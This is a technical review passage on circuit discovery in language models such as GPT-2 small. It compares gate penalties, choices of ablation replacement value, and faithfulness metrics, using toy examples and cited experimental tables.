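| ACDC | rise in divergence at each deletion | threshold $\tau$ | yes |
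| Hard concrete gates, fixed coefficient | expected number of open gates | coefficient | yes |
| UGS | expected number of edges, plus a surcharge at little-used units | price per edge | yes |
| Edge Pruning | distance from a target sparsity | target | yes, except for small changes to the cutoff |
| EAP and EAP-IG | number of edges kept from the ranking | *k* | no |
| IBCircuit | information that passes the gates | *k* and the coefficient | not in principle |

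An Edge Pruning run on GPT-2 small takes about 45 minutes, so finding circuits of ten sizes takes about 7.5 hours. That is manageable, but the same sweep on CodeLlama-13B would take about 11,000 GPU-hours. Using a single ranking for all sizes is therefore an advantage for large models, provided that the ranking is equally good at every size.

### Gates that settle between 0 and 1

A made-up example shows how the information penalty and the count penalty differ. Suppose setting a component's gate to $\lambda$ raises the loss by $b\,(1-\lambda)^2$, where $b$ is the damage from removing the component completely. A quadratic is reasonable because the KL divergence from the full model and its slope are both zero when every gate is open. One component has $b=2$, another has $b=0.2$, and their effects on the loss add.

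For a component with a single dimension, the average information penalty is $-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda+\lambda^2$. With a coefficient of 0.5, the best gate is the one at which opening it slightly further would save exactly as much loss as it would add in penalty:

$$2b\,(1-\lambda)=0.5\left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+2\lambda\right).$$

The solutions are $\lambda=0.63$ for the important component and $\lambda=0.20$ for the other. Both gates would lie strictly between 0 and 1 for any positive $b$ and coefficient, because the penalty is flat at 0 and infinite at 1.

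With a count penalty of 0.5 per open gate, each component is either kept or removed. Keeping the first component adds 0.5 to the penalty but reduces the loss by 2, so it stays. Keeping the second also adds 0.5 but reduces the loss by only 0.2, so it is removed. The penalty is the same however far a gate is open, so the best value for the remaining gate is exactly 1.

The next table repeats the information-penalty example with three coefficients. The last column keeps the component with the higher gate at full strength and removes the other.

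| Coefficient | Gate, $b=2$ | Gate, $b=0.2$ | Average gate | Loss with these gates | Loss after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.48 | 0.20 |

Bian and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind on the IOI task. (They call the coefficient $\beta$ in the objective and $\alpha$ in the experiments.) After the same number of training steps, a larger coefficient gave a lower average gate and a higher KL divergence. They interpret the lower average as a sparser circuit and advise choosing the coefficient by whether sparsity or low divergence matters more.

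The toy case shows the same trend, but the finished circuit is identical in all three rows. The average gate does not measure circuit size, because the number of components depends on *k*, which the researcher sets after training. The divergence in the sweep also appears to come from the noisy model during training, and the finished circuit's divergence can differ greatly from it. The sweep confirms that the penalty affects the gates as intended, but it does not show which coefficient gives the best circuit of a given size, such as 30 heads.

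A fixed cutoff would be a poor choice for such gates, because a cutoff of 0.5 would keep both components in the first row, one in the second and neither in the third. Keeping the top *k* components avoids this because it depends only on the order of the gates.

### Redundant components

The gates keep the same order at every coefficient in this example only because the two components don't interact. Suppose instead that two heads do the same job and their signals add up, so two half-open gates work about as well as one open gate. The information penalty is lower for two gates at 0.5 (0.89 nats) than for one gate at 0.9 and one closed (2.21 nats). A count penalty is lower for the single open gate (1 rather than 2).

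The information penalty favours spreading work across heads because it rises faster the further a gate opens. If ten heads can share the work, opening each gate to 0.1 would add only 0.15 nats in total, whereas a count penalty would count all ten. Real heads may not share work so neatly, since the noise from partly closed gates also passes through the later layers. But when sharing is possible, the information penalty tends to keep every backup head's gate slightly open, while the count penalty tends to keep one open and close the rest.

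After training with a count penalty, one head's gate is at 1 and the other's is at 0, so any cutoff between them gives the same circuit, which reproduces the output but omits the backup. After training with an information penalty, both gates are about 0.5, so a cutoff will usually keep both heads or drop both. Dropping both removes the function they shared, even though it was important enough to be preserved in training. This risk grows with the number of backups. Ten heads with gates of 0.1 would all rank below a single, much less useful head with a gate of 0.2.

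Adding a third head to the pair shows that the best coefficient can depend on the circuit size. Say the third head does a different job alone, and let the loss be

$$2\,\max(0,\,1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2+0.5\,(1-\lambda_3)^2.$$

Losing the pair's job costs 2, and losing the single head's job costs 0.5. Minimizing this loss plus the information penalty gives the following gates, with ties between the two backups broken at random:

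| Coefficient | Each head of the pair | Single head | Loss, top head kept | Loss, top two kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the low coefficient, the gates are open nearly as far as is useful. Each head of the pair needs to supply only half of the signal, so both rank below the single head. This ranking gives the best two-head circuit but the worst one-head circuit. With the high coefficient, the gates are nearly closed and a small increase in signal from the pair helps most, so both of its heads rank first. This ranking gives the best one-head circuit, but the second head it adds duplicates the first.

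This may be why Bian and colleagues chose higher coefficients when they wanted circuits with fewer edges. One run ranks all the components, but only for a particular level of noise, and a small circuit resembles a model in which nearly everything outside the circuit is noise. A count penalty would find the best circuit of each size here, but it would need a separate run for each. A penalty below 0.5 per head would keep two heads, and a penalty between 0.5 and 2 would keep one.

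Picking one backup is correct if the aim is to find the smallest set of components that can produce the behaviour. Equal gates on both backups provide useful information for describing everything the model uses, but the cutoff may then discard that information.

### The objection to fractional gates

IBCircuit produces fractional gates on purpose, but in methods that aim for gates of 0 or 1, fractional gates are a failure of training. Li and Janson's objection to directly training gates applies whether the penalty is on the sum of the gates ($L_1$) or the sum of their squares ($L_2$).

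In the example with $b=2$ and $b=0.2$, an $L_1$ penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 gives gates of 0.875 and 0, while an $L_2$ penalty gives 0.80 and 0.29. The $L_1$ penalty can close a gate completely, but it also leaves the useful gate slightly closed. Because the KL divergence is flat around the full model, closing a gate slightly barely reduces faithfulness, while the penalty falls at a constant rate. Every open gate therefore settles below 1, at the point where closing it further would raise the KL divergence as fast as it lowers the penalty.

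A gate of 0.875 does little harm, since the cutoff will set it to 1. A fractional gate is a bigger problem when the circuit needs that fraction to match the full model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other heads in a circuit for IOI raise the logit difference by 4.8, a Negative Name Mover lowers it by 2.4, and the full model's difference is 3.6. Training can match the full model exactly by setting the Negative Name Mover's gate to 0.5. The cutoff must then either restore the head fully, which gives a difference of 2.4, or remove it, which gives 4.8. Neither circuit matches the full model, because the good training loss depended on a fractional gate, which the final circuit can't have.

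Random on-or-off gates are one answer to this objection. If a component is on with probability $q$ and a count price of 0.5 applies, the expected cost is

$$(1-q)\,b+0.5\,q.$$

This is linear in $q$, so it is lowest at $q = 1$ if $b$ is above 0.5 and at $q = 0$ if $b$ is below 0.5. With many interacting components, the expected objective is still linear in each probability with the others fixed, so some all-or-nothing choice is always among the best solutions. Li and Janson prefer to optimize probabilities for this reason.

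Random gates don't remove every obstacle. For two redundant heads with $b=2$ and on-probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the expected cost is

$$2(1-q_1)(1-q_2)+0.5(q_1+q_2).$$

The objective reaches its minimum, 0.5, when exactly one head is kept. But if both probabilities start equal, the average gradient moves both towards 0.75, where the gradient is zero and the objective is 0.875. This point is a saddle, so any small difference between the heads grows and training keeps only one of them. Which one it keeps depends on chance, and this could explain some of the variation in edges that Bhaskar and colleagues found between random seeds.

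Practical methods also allow some gate samples to be fractional, and many of the hard concrete gates in Li and Janson's runs never settled near 0 or 1. Li and Janson kept only edges whose trainable parameter was above 0.5, because adding those between −1 and 0.5 generally made no difference to performance. This range corresponds to values of 0.22 to 0.65 for the final gate that Louizos and colleagues use. Most of the undecided edges therefore seem unnecessary to the circuit, at least on IOI and Greater-Than.

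Adding noise is a weaker solution because it leaves the gates fractional. A half-open Negative Name Mover would send a random signal along with its weakened output, so the logit difference would vary from run to run and the KL divergence would usually rise. This discourages using a gate to scale a component's output but doesn't prevent it, so a cutoff is still needed to decide which components to keep.

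### Sharpening the gates during training

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, remove weights from image classifiers during training by making gates gradually harder, without random draws. Each weight has a gate $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $s$ is a trainable number and $\beta$ is a sharpness that all gates share. The loss includes a penalty on the sum of the gates. During training, $\beta$ rises exponentially from 1 to a final value such as 200, and at the end the method keeps every weight with a positive $s$.

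With $s=0.05$, the gate is 0.51 at $\beta=1$, 0.62 at $\beta=10$ and 0.99 at $\beta=100$. With $s=-0.05$, it is 0.49, 0.38 and 0.01. The gates are soft and easy to adjust early in training, and later they approach a step function. When every gate is 0 or 1, the sum of the gates equals the number of gates at 1, so the $L_1$ penalty equals the $L_0$ penalty.

Savarese and colleagues show that the objective becomes the count-penalized one as $\beta$ goes to infinity. But the fractional minima remain at any finite $\beta$, because each gate value between 0 and 1 still corresponds to some value of $s$. In the toy example, the $L_1$ penalty favours a gate of 0.875, which requires $s=1.95$ at $\beta=1$ and $s=0.0097$ at $\beta=200$.

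Increasing $\beta$ makes it harder for a gate to stay at an intermediate value. A gate lies between 0.1 and 0.9 when $s$ is within about 2.2 of zero at $\beta=1$, but only within 0.011 at $\beta=200$. A training step of ordinary size will move $s$ out of such a narrow interval, and outside it the slope is too small to move the gate back. These training dynamics make the gates nearly binary, but they don't guarantee the right choice for each gate. Raising $\beta$ too far also ends learning early, because the gates stop changing once the slopes vanish. Savarese and colleagues recommend a final $\beta$ of about 150 to 200.

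In tests on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, continuous sparsification could remove 94.4% of the weights while staying within two percentage points of the original accuracy, compared with 13.6% for the hard concrete method. These experiments trained the weights along with the gates, so the remaining weights could adapt. Circuit discovery freezes the weights, so the result may not carry over.

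Continuous sparsification offers no direct control over network size. The starting value of $s$ affected sparsity much more than the penalty coefficient did, so Savarese and colleagues ran the method with 11 starting values between −0.3 and 0.3 to get networks of different sizes. These runs would take 4,675 epochs (passes through the training data) if done one after another. An older method, which repeatedly removes the smallest weights, produced 30 sizes in a single run of 2,550 epochs. Continuous sparsification was faster only when all its runs could be done in parallel.

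*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies the method to a language model from Google. The components are the latents of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, most of them inactive on any one prompt. Each latent is meant to represent a single concept, which a whole attention head rarely does. The post uses four autoencoders in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and learns a separate mask over their latents at each position in the prompt. Training aims to match the full model's logit difference, and a removed latent is set to its mean value at that position.

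The post trains ten masks with different coefficients to test how much the result depends on the sparsity penalty. Latents in the smaller circuits were nearly always in the larger ones too. If this holds in general, separate runs can be used to rank components by the highest penalty they survive. However, the post gives no figure for the overlap. The gates also involve no random draws, so the runs may agree partly because they start in the same way. Nested circuits also don't rule out an arbitrary choice between backup components, because every run might make the same choice.

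A reader's comment under the post raises this problem by comparing the method with lasso, a form of regression that uses an $L_1$ penalty. Lasso tends to select one variable from a strongly interacting group, and it can miss the whole group if the variables matter only in combination. The standard remedy is to add a squared penalty, but the commenter doubted that this would suit circuit finding, which needs strong pressure towards zero. IBCircuit's information penalty is close to $1.5\lambda^2$ for small gates, so it acts much like a squared penalty. It therefore spreads weight across backup components and fails to push the last small gates to zero.

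### Applying the cutoff and measuring the loss again

The methods also differ in how they turn their gates into a list of components. IBCircuit uses the lowest threshold that leaves at most *k* gates above it. Taken literally, this rule would drop both heads if two had equal gates and there were room for only one, but such ties should be rare.

Bhaskar and colleagues set the threshold in Edge Pruning by averaging all the gates and then searching for the value at which the share of gates rounded up to 1 equals that average. For example, gates of 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 average 0.6, so the highest three of the five are kept, which any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 achieves. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8, which suggests that some gates were still fractional when training stopped, because if all of them were at 0 or 1, any threshold in between would work. This rule preserves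 the sum of the gates, but it can't ensure that the circuit still behaves in the same way.

The loss of the circuit left after the cutoff can be higher or lower than the last training loss, because no training step ran that exact circuit. In the example with two independent components and a coefficient of 0.5, the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.20 after the cutoff because the important component returns to full strength. In the example with three heads and a coefficient of 0.05, keeping only the top head raises the loss from about 0.03 with the trained gates to 2.

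Savarese and colleagues saw a severe case of this with hard concrete gates. When they replaced the random gates with the fixed ones that Louizos and colleagues recommend for use after training, the results were poor, and above 90% sparsity the accuracy was close to random guessing. Drawing several random masks and keeping the best one improved the results drastically at high sparsity. The trained gate probabilities thus contained good subnetworks that the standard conversion did not recover, and the training loss alone would not have revealed this problem.

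Measuring faithfulness at one circuit size isn't enough either. Li and Janson note that adding an edge can raise the loss under any of the ablation methods they consider, so a larger circuit isn't necessarily more faithful than a smaller one inside it. For instance, a Negative Name Mover may bring the logit difference closer to the full model's in one circuit but push it further away in another that lacks some of the heads it normally offsets. Evaluating a method that ranks components therefore requires running the model again at each *k* of interest, with every gate at exactly 0 or 1. These runs need only forward passes, so they take far less compute than training the gates did.

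## What replaces a removed component

A closed gate still passes on a replacement value, even in a finished circuit where every gate is exactly 0 or 1. When a gate is half open, the choice of replacement can determine whether the answer gets through. Suppose a head outputs 6 when the first name in an IOI sentence is the answer and 4 when the second one is. On a sentence where it outputs 6, a gate of 0.5 passes on 3 if the replacement is zero, 5.5 if it is the mean, 5, and 5 if it is the 4 from a counterfactual prompt with the opposite answer. Later layers can still recover the answer from 5.5, because the other kind of sentence would give 4.5. They can't recover it with the counterfactual replacement, because both kinds of sentence give 5.

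Soft and hard methods can each use any replacement value. IBCircuit and Edge Pruning differ in both their gates and their replacement values, so a difference between their circuits could come from either.

### What each replacement removes and inserts

| Replacement | What it removes | What it may insert | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | the whole signal, including the part common to all prompts | a value that later layers never normally receive | nothing |
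| Mean | whatever varies between the reference prompts | an average that no single prompt produces | a reference set |
| Random prompt | everything specific to this prompt | facts about a different prompt | a set of prompts and a way to line up their tokens |
| Counterfactual prompt | only what differs between the two prompts | evidence for the counterfactual answer | a matched partner for every prompt |
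| Gaussian noise | some or nearly all of the signal, depending on the noise level | random values, possibly far outside the normal range | the noise level and where to apply it |
| Learned constant | everything specific to this prompt | as little as training can manage | a training run for each circuit |

Replacing a component's activation with its mean can leak information about the input. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position, and IOI sentences vary in length, so at the last position of the longest sentence the mean is just that sentence's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by computing one mean over all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

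Replacing a component's activation with one from a random prompt works much better when all the prompts share a template. In Greater-Than, two prompts differ only in the noun and the years, so the replacement activation is consistent with most of its new context. IOI prompts have many sentence structures, so the replacement may come from a position where the other prompt had an unrelated word. Li and Janson found that this method gave relatively low losses on Greater-Than and high losses on IOI.

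Counterfactual prompts avoid that problem because the researcher keeps nearly every token the same, but some behaviours don't allow such close matches. Li and Janson's examples include adding "not" to a sentence, which shifts every later word by one position, and reversing the order of two directions.

The choice of counterfactual also affects which task the experiment tests. In the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that replacing a name in IOI with a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name. They still prefer counterfactual activations, partly because a component then takes only values that it would produce on some prompt.

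### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson think that realistic replacement values are not enough. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. The first is deletion, where the model loses information it needed. The second, which they call spoofing, is the insertion of misleading information. The new value may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the signals from intact components and produce a combination that was absent from the model's training.

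Their simplest example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, in which a single component tells the inputs apart. Without that component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the KL divergence from the original prediction is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Replacing the component's value with its value from the other input makes the classifier assign probability 1 to the wrong label, so the divergence is infinite. Although the inserted value is realistic, nearly all of the divergence comes from the false information it adds rather than from the loss of the original information.

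They also doubt that "realistic" means much inside a network. The activations in a layer nearly determine one another, so changing any one of them almost always creates a combination that no prompt would produce. Training with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, could teach later layers to treat zero as the absence of a signal, but it would produce a different model from the one under study, and probably a more redundant one.

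Whether insertion is a flaw depends on the question. Pushing the model towards "John" is a reasonable way to find which components distinguish "Mary" from "John", and a large effect is useful for that purpose. But it is a poor way to measure how well the model could do without a component, which is what Li and Janson want to measure.

### Optimal ablation

Their answer is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm. Let $p(X)$ be the full model's prediction on a random prompt $X$ from the task, and let $p_a(X)$ be its prediction when the component always has the value $a$. The expected loss is

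$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(X)\,\|\,p_a(X)\big)\big],$$

and optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that minimizes it.

No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. The proof is short. Any such replacement is a value $A$, possibly random, drawn without regard to $X$. Once $A$ takes some value $a$, the expected loss over prompts is $g(a)$, because knowing $A$ says nothing about which prompt came up. The overall expected loss is therefore the average of $g(A)$, and since $g(A)\ge g(a^*)$ for every possible value,

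$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]\ge g(a^*).$$

The replacement $A$ is constant if it is zero or the mean, but varies if it is an activation from a random prompt. The proof does not cover counterfactual activations because they depend on the prompt being run, so they could do better than the best constant.

The mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the output depends linearly on the component, with coefficients unrelated to the component's value. Neither condition holds for a language model scored by KL divergence, and no formula gives the best constant, $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so their constant is good but not provably optimal.

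The first test was to ablate each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small separately on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The loss gap in the table is the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the ablation.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal-ablation gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
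| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the apparent damage from zero ablation can be avoided without giving the model any information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute that excess entirely to spoofing. In the counterfactual row, the median component has almost the same gap under both methods, but the average gap is over eight times as large under counterfactual replacement, so the two methods must disagree strongly about a small number of components with large effects.

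For circuits, Li and Janson trained masks separately under each replacement. With 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random-prompt ablation. The proof doesn't strictly cover these comparisons, both because of the exception for counterfactuals and because optimal ablation was more restricted here than mean ablation. It used one constant for all token positions, while mean ablation used a separate value for each position.

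Manual circuits also look better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of equal size still had 29% lower loss than the manual one on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than, but under the other replacements, even circuits smaller than the manual ones had 70% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because careful manual work ought to have found the important parts. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the manual circuits are nearly right, and a method that made every circuit look better would also narrow the gap.

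### Whether the constant helps too much

The main worry about optimal ablation is that a constant trained to produce the right behaviour might perform part of the circuit's task as well as replace the removed component. In GPT-2 small, one constant vector for each head, each MLP and the embedding adds up to about 19,000 trainable numbers, compared with 144 gates in IBCircuit's node version.

Li and Janson reply that a constant contains no information about the prompt and adds no computation, so the remaining components still have to work out whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". They also limit how much the constants can be tuned by using one per unit, shared by every cut edge from that unit. When they train constants and masks together with UGS, they update each constant only through fully closed edges, because training might otherwise produce a value that works well only when blended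 with the real signal.

To test the objection that constants alone could create the behaviour, they compared trained circuits with random ones of similar size (400 to 500 edges for IOI and 200 to 300 for Greater-Than). If the objection were correct, the random circuits should also do well.

| Replacement | IOI, random circuits | IOI, trained circuit | Greater-Than, random circuits | Greater-Than, trained circuit |
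|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.033 |
| Random prompt | 6.53 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 0.056 |
| Counterfactual | 4.26 | 0.19 | 1.79 | 0.021 |
| Optimal constant | 2.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.029 |

Constants help random circuits, but the random circuits' loss is still 15 times that of the trained circuit on IOI and 31 times on Greater-Than. Li and Janson stress that the gap between random and trained circuits is widest for optimal ablation when measured in standard deviations of the random circuits' losses. Measured as a ratio, the gap is wider for counterfactual ablation (22 times on IOI and 85 times on Greater-Than). In this comparison, they trained the constants for only 200 batches, against 10,000 in a full run, but they report that more training seldom helped the random circuits much.

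Random circuits are an easy test, however, because most of them contain no complete route for the relevant information. A circuit is a harder test if it contains a mechanism that could do the task but normally doesn't. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring such a mechanism into use, but they think a model is unlikely to have many of them, since they would waste capacity. GPT-2 small does have some, called backup heads.

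A constant can also contain information about the task in general. In Greater-Than, endings in the 80s and 90s are right for most start years, so a constant that favours them will be right fairly often even if no component reads the year. Li and Janson's definition allows this, because it measures how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt. But if someone presents the circuit as the full explanation of the behaviour, the description should include the constants.

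*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the manual IOI circuit separately on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. With optimal constants, the circuit matched the model on virtually all the prompts the model gets right but on only 10.0% of those it gets wrong, compared with 15.2% under mean ablation and 40.6% under counterfactual ablation. The constants thus made the circuit better at the task than the model it was meant to imitate. Training them against the model's own predictions doesn't prevent this, probably because errors are rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts) and hardly affect the average loss. Counterfactual ablation reproduced more of the errors, but it also changed about 9% of the model's right answers. For circuits from Edge Pruning, however, optimal constants reproduced slightly more errors than the mean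 did.

### Noise compared with counterfactual prompts

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with counterfactual prompts by restoring components rather than removing them. They corrupted the prompt, then restored one component's original activation and measured how far the model's output moved back toward the right answer. To corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words or swapped in a similar landmark, such as the Colosseum.

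In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, noise made a group of MLP layers around layer 16 look crucial for recalling facts. This peak in importance nearly disappeared with swapped words, and across settings it was two to five times as high with noise. The two methods also identified different heads on IOI. Measured by KL divergence, swapping names identified three of the four S-Inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, while noise identified two. Noise also made a head that helps detect the repeated name appear to harm performance.

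Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. Name Mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. This is weak evidence of disruption, because we would also expect an even split if the noise had only removed the information about which name appeared twice. In a stronger test, restoring the S-Inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a name swap but only 49% of it after noise, so the noise must have damaged something else that the Name Movers rely on.

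They recommend swapping words when the tokens can be matched, and using noise otherwise. They don't claim that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peaks. A weakness of swapping is that the result depends on which word is swapped. Changing only the second mention of the repeated name revealed one of the three Name Movers, while changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique.

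Noise can also remove too little information. Li and Janson repeated the fact-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with a constant in place of the noisy subject. The probability of the right answer, 30.6% on intact prompts, fell to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant, even though they had trained the constant to harm performance as little as possible. The noisy embeddings evidently still contained some information about the subject. The constant also made it clearer where the model recalls the fact. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas under noise no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%.

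These findings apply only partly to IBCircuit. It adds matched noise to the components' outputs instead of the words, so the values are less extreme, but they can still form a combination that the model never produces.

### When the choice matters

Mueller and colleagues ran EAP, the gradient-based edge scoring method, with three different replacements and tested all the resulting circuits under counterfactual ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average distance from the full model's behaviour (0 is best) was 0.03 with counterfactual replacements, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with learned constants. They note that counterfactual replacements had an advantage because the test used the same ablation. On a model with a known circuit, where checking the answer requires no ablation, counterfactual replacements narrowly came last, scoring 0.73 against 0.77 for constants and 0.78 for means, on a scale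 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment also didn't fully test optimal ablation, because they trained the constants in advance instead of together with the circuit.

In some experiments, the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. The paper reports that removing the heads behind this habit restored ordinary addition on 100% of prompts, whether the replacement was zero, a mean, or an activation from a matching prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed whole circuits by setting them to zero and reached the same conclusions when they used means instead.

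Both of those experiments remove a limited set of components, whereas testing whether a circuit is sufficient means removing everything outside it. A 1,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 small leaves more than 31,000 edges with replacement values, and small distortions in each can add up. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), for example, the circuits for completing Python documentation use counterfactual activations outside the circuit. When mean activations were used instead, accuracy fell to zero for circuits in two models but stayed at 92% in a third. The paper suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement as more edges are cut.

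*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes a related criticism of searches that keep a subset and ablate everything else. The ablation pushes the model further from its normal operation for some subsets than for others, for reasons unrelated to whether the subset is the real circuit. A low score can therefore mean that the circuit lacks something important, or only that ablating the other components disrupted the model more.

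## How faithfulness is tested, and where the tests fail

The same tests apply to any finished circuit, whether it came from a soft or a hard method. Most papers report a single faithfulness score, but there are five common tests, and a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a good circuit should show |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | ablates everything outside the circuit | the full model's behaviour |
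| Necessity, or completeness | ablates the circuit and keeps the rest | loss of the behaviour |
| Minimality | removes one more component from the circuit | a worse result each time |
| Overlap | compares the circuit with one that people found by hand | mostly the same components |
| Recovery | runs the method on a model built around a known circuit | exactly that circuit |

Faithfulness scores nearly always measure sufficiency. Discovery methods optimize sufficiency during the search, directly or through an estimate, so it is the test they are most likely to pass.

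### The normalized faithfulness score

A logit difference of 2.8 means little unless one knows what the full model scores. Researchers therefore usually place the circuit between two reference points, the full model and the model with everything ablated:

$$F(\mathcal{C})=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{G})-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the task score, with $m(\mathcal{G})$ for the full model and $m(\mathcal{C})$ for the circuit. The baseline $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when counterfactual signals replace everything, which is the same as running the model on the counterfactual prompt. A circuit gets 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the baseline.

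A circuit's faithfulness score depends on which counterfactual prompt sets the baseline. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56. Suppose a circuit reaches 2.8. If the counterfactual replaces the second "John" with "Sally", Mary and John become about equally likely, so the baseline is about 0 and the circuit scores 2.8/3.56, or 0.79. If the counterfactual replaces the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer flips and the baseline is about −3.56. A circuit with the same 2.8 then scores 6.36/7.12, or 0.89, although it is no closer to the full model.

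The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for a separate circuit for each prompt and give three examples from multiple-choice marketing questions. The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the task score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The counterfactual prompt keeps the options but removes the question.

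| Question | Full model | Counterfactual | Circuit | Normalized score | Their alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

On question 2, the model does better without the question than with it. The denominator is then negative, so a circuit that does worse than both reference points scores above 1.

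Wu and Barez's alternative, normalized deviation faithfulness, is $\max(0,\,1-|1-F|)$. It stays between 0 and 1 and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. But it keeps the same denominator, so it remains sensitive when the two reference points are close together. The circuit is only 0.14 away from the full model on question 1 and 1.09 away on question 3, yet it scores 0 on both.

The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 83%, but dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives 238%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same effect with the IOI circuit, which was found by hand. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages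 and reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Averaging the percentages instead gave substantially higher figures, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

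### Six choices that define an ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when ablating part of a transformer:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons;
- whether to replace a unit's whole output, one edge, or one complete path from input to output;
- which replacement value to use;
- whether to ablate every token position or only some;
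- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or repair a run on the counterfactual one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that agreed on all six.

They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole units raised the score substantially. Replacement values from single prompts gave lower scores than means did, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole units. Ablating every token position, instead of following the positions in the circuit's description, consistently lowered the score. Averaging over more prompts raised it. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis ablates edges and follows those positions. That test gave a median score well above 100%, which would have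 made the circuit look less convincing than the published 87%.

Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient through damage, by running the original prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit, or through repair, by running the counterfactual prompt and restoring the circuit's original activations. In the repair test, the restored signals can also travel along edges outside the circuit, so the result may depend on connections that the test is supposed to exclude.

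Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including the general information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to compute that information itself. Mean ablation over IOI-like prompts preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Neither test is wrong, but they require different circuits. Some of the six choices have clearer answers. For example, Miller and colleagues say that if a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges.

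Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an idea of how much the replacement value can matter in newer models. They found IOI circuits with EAP-IG and scored each one twice, with counterfactual activations and with zeros outside the circuit:

| Model | Counterfactual | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
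| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit's task score was also only 1.2 times that of random circuits of the same size. The perfect score in that row is therefore weak evidence that the method found the right components.

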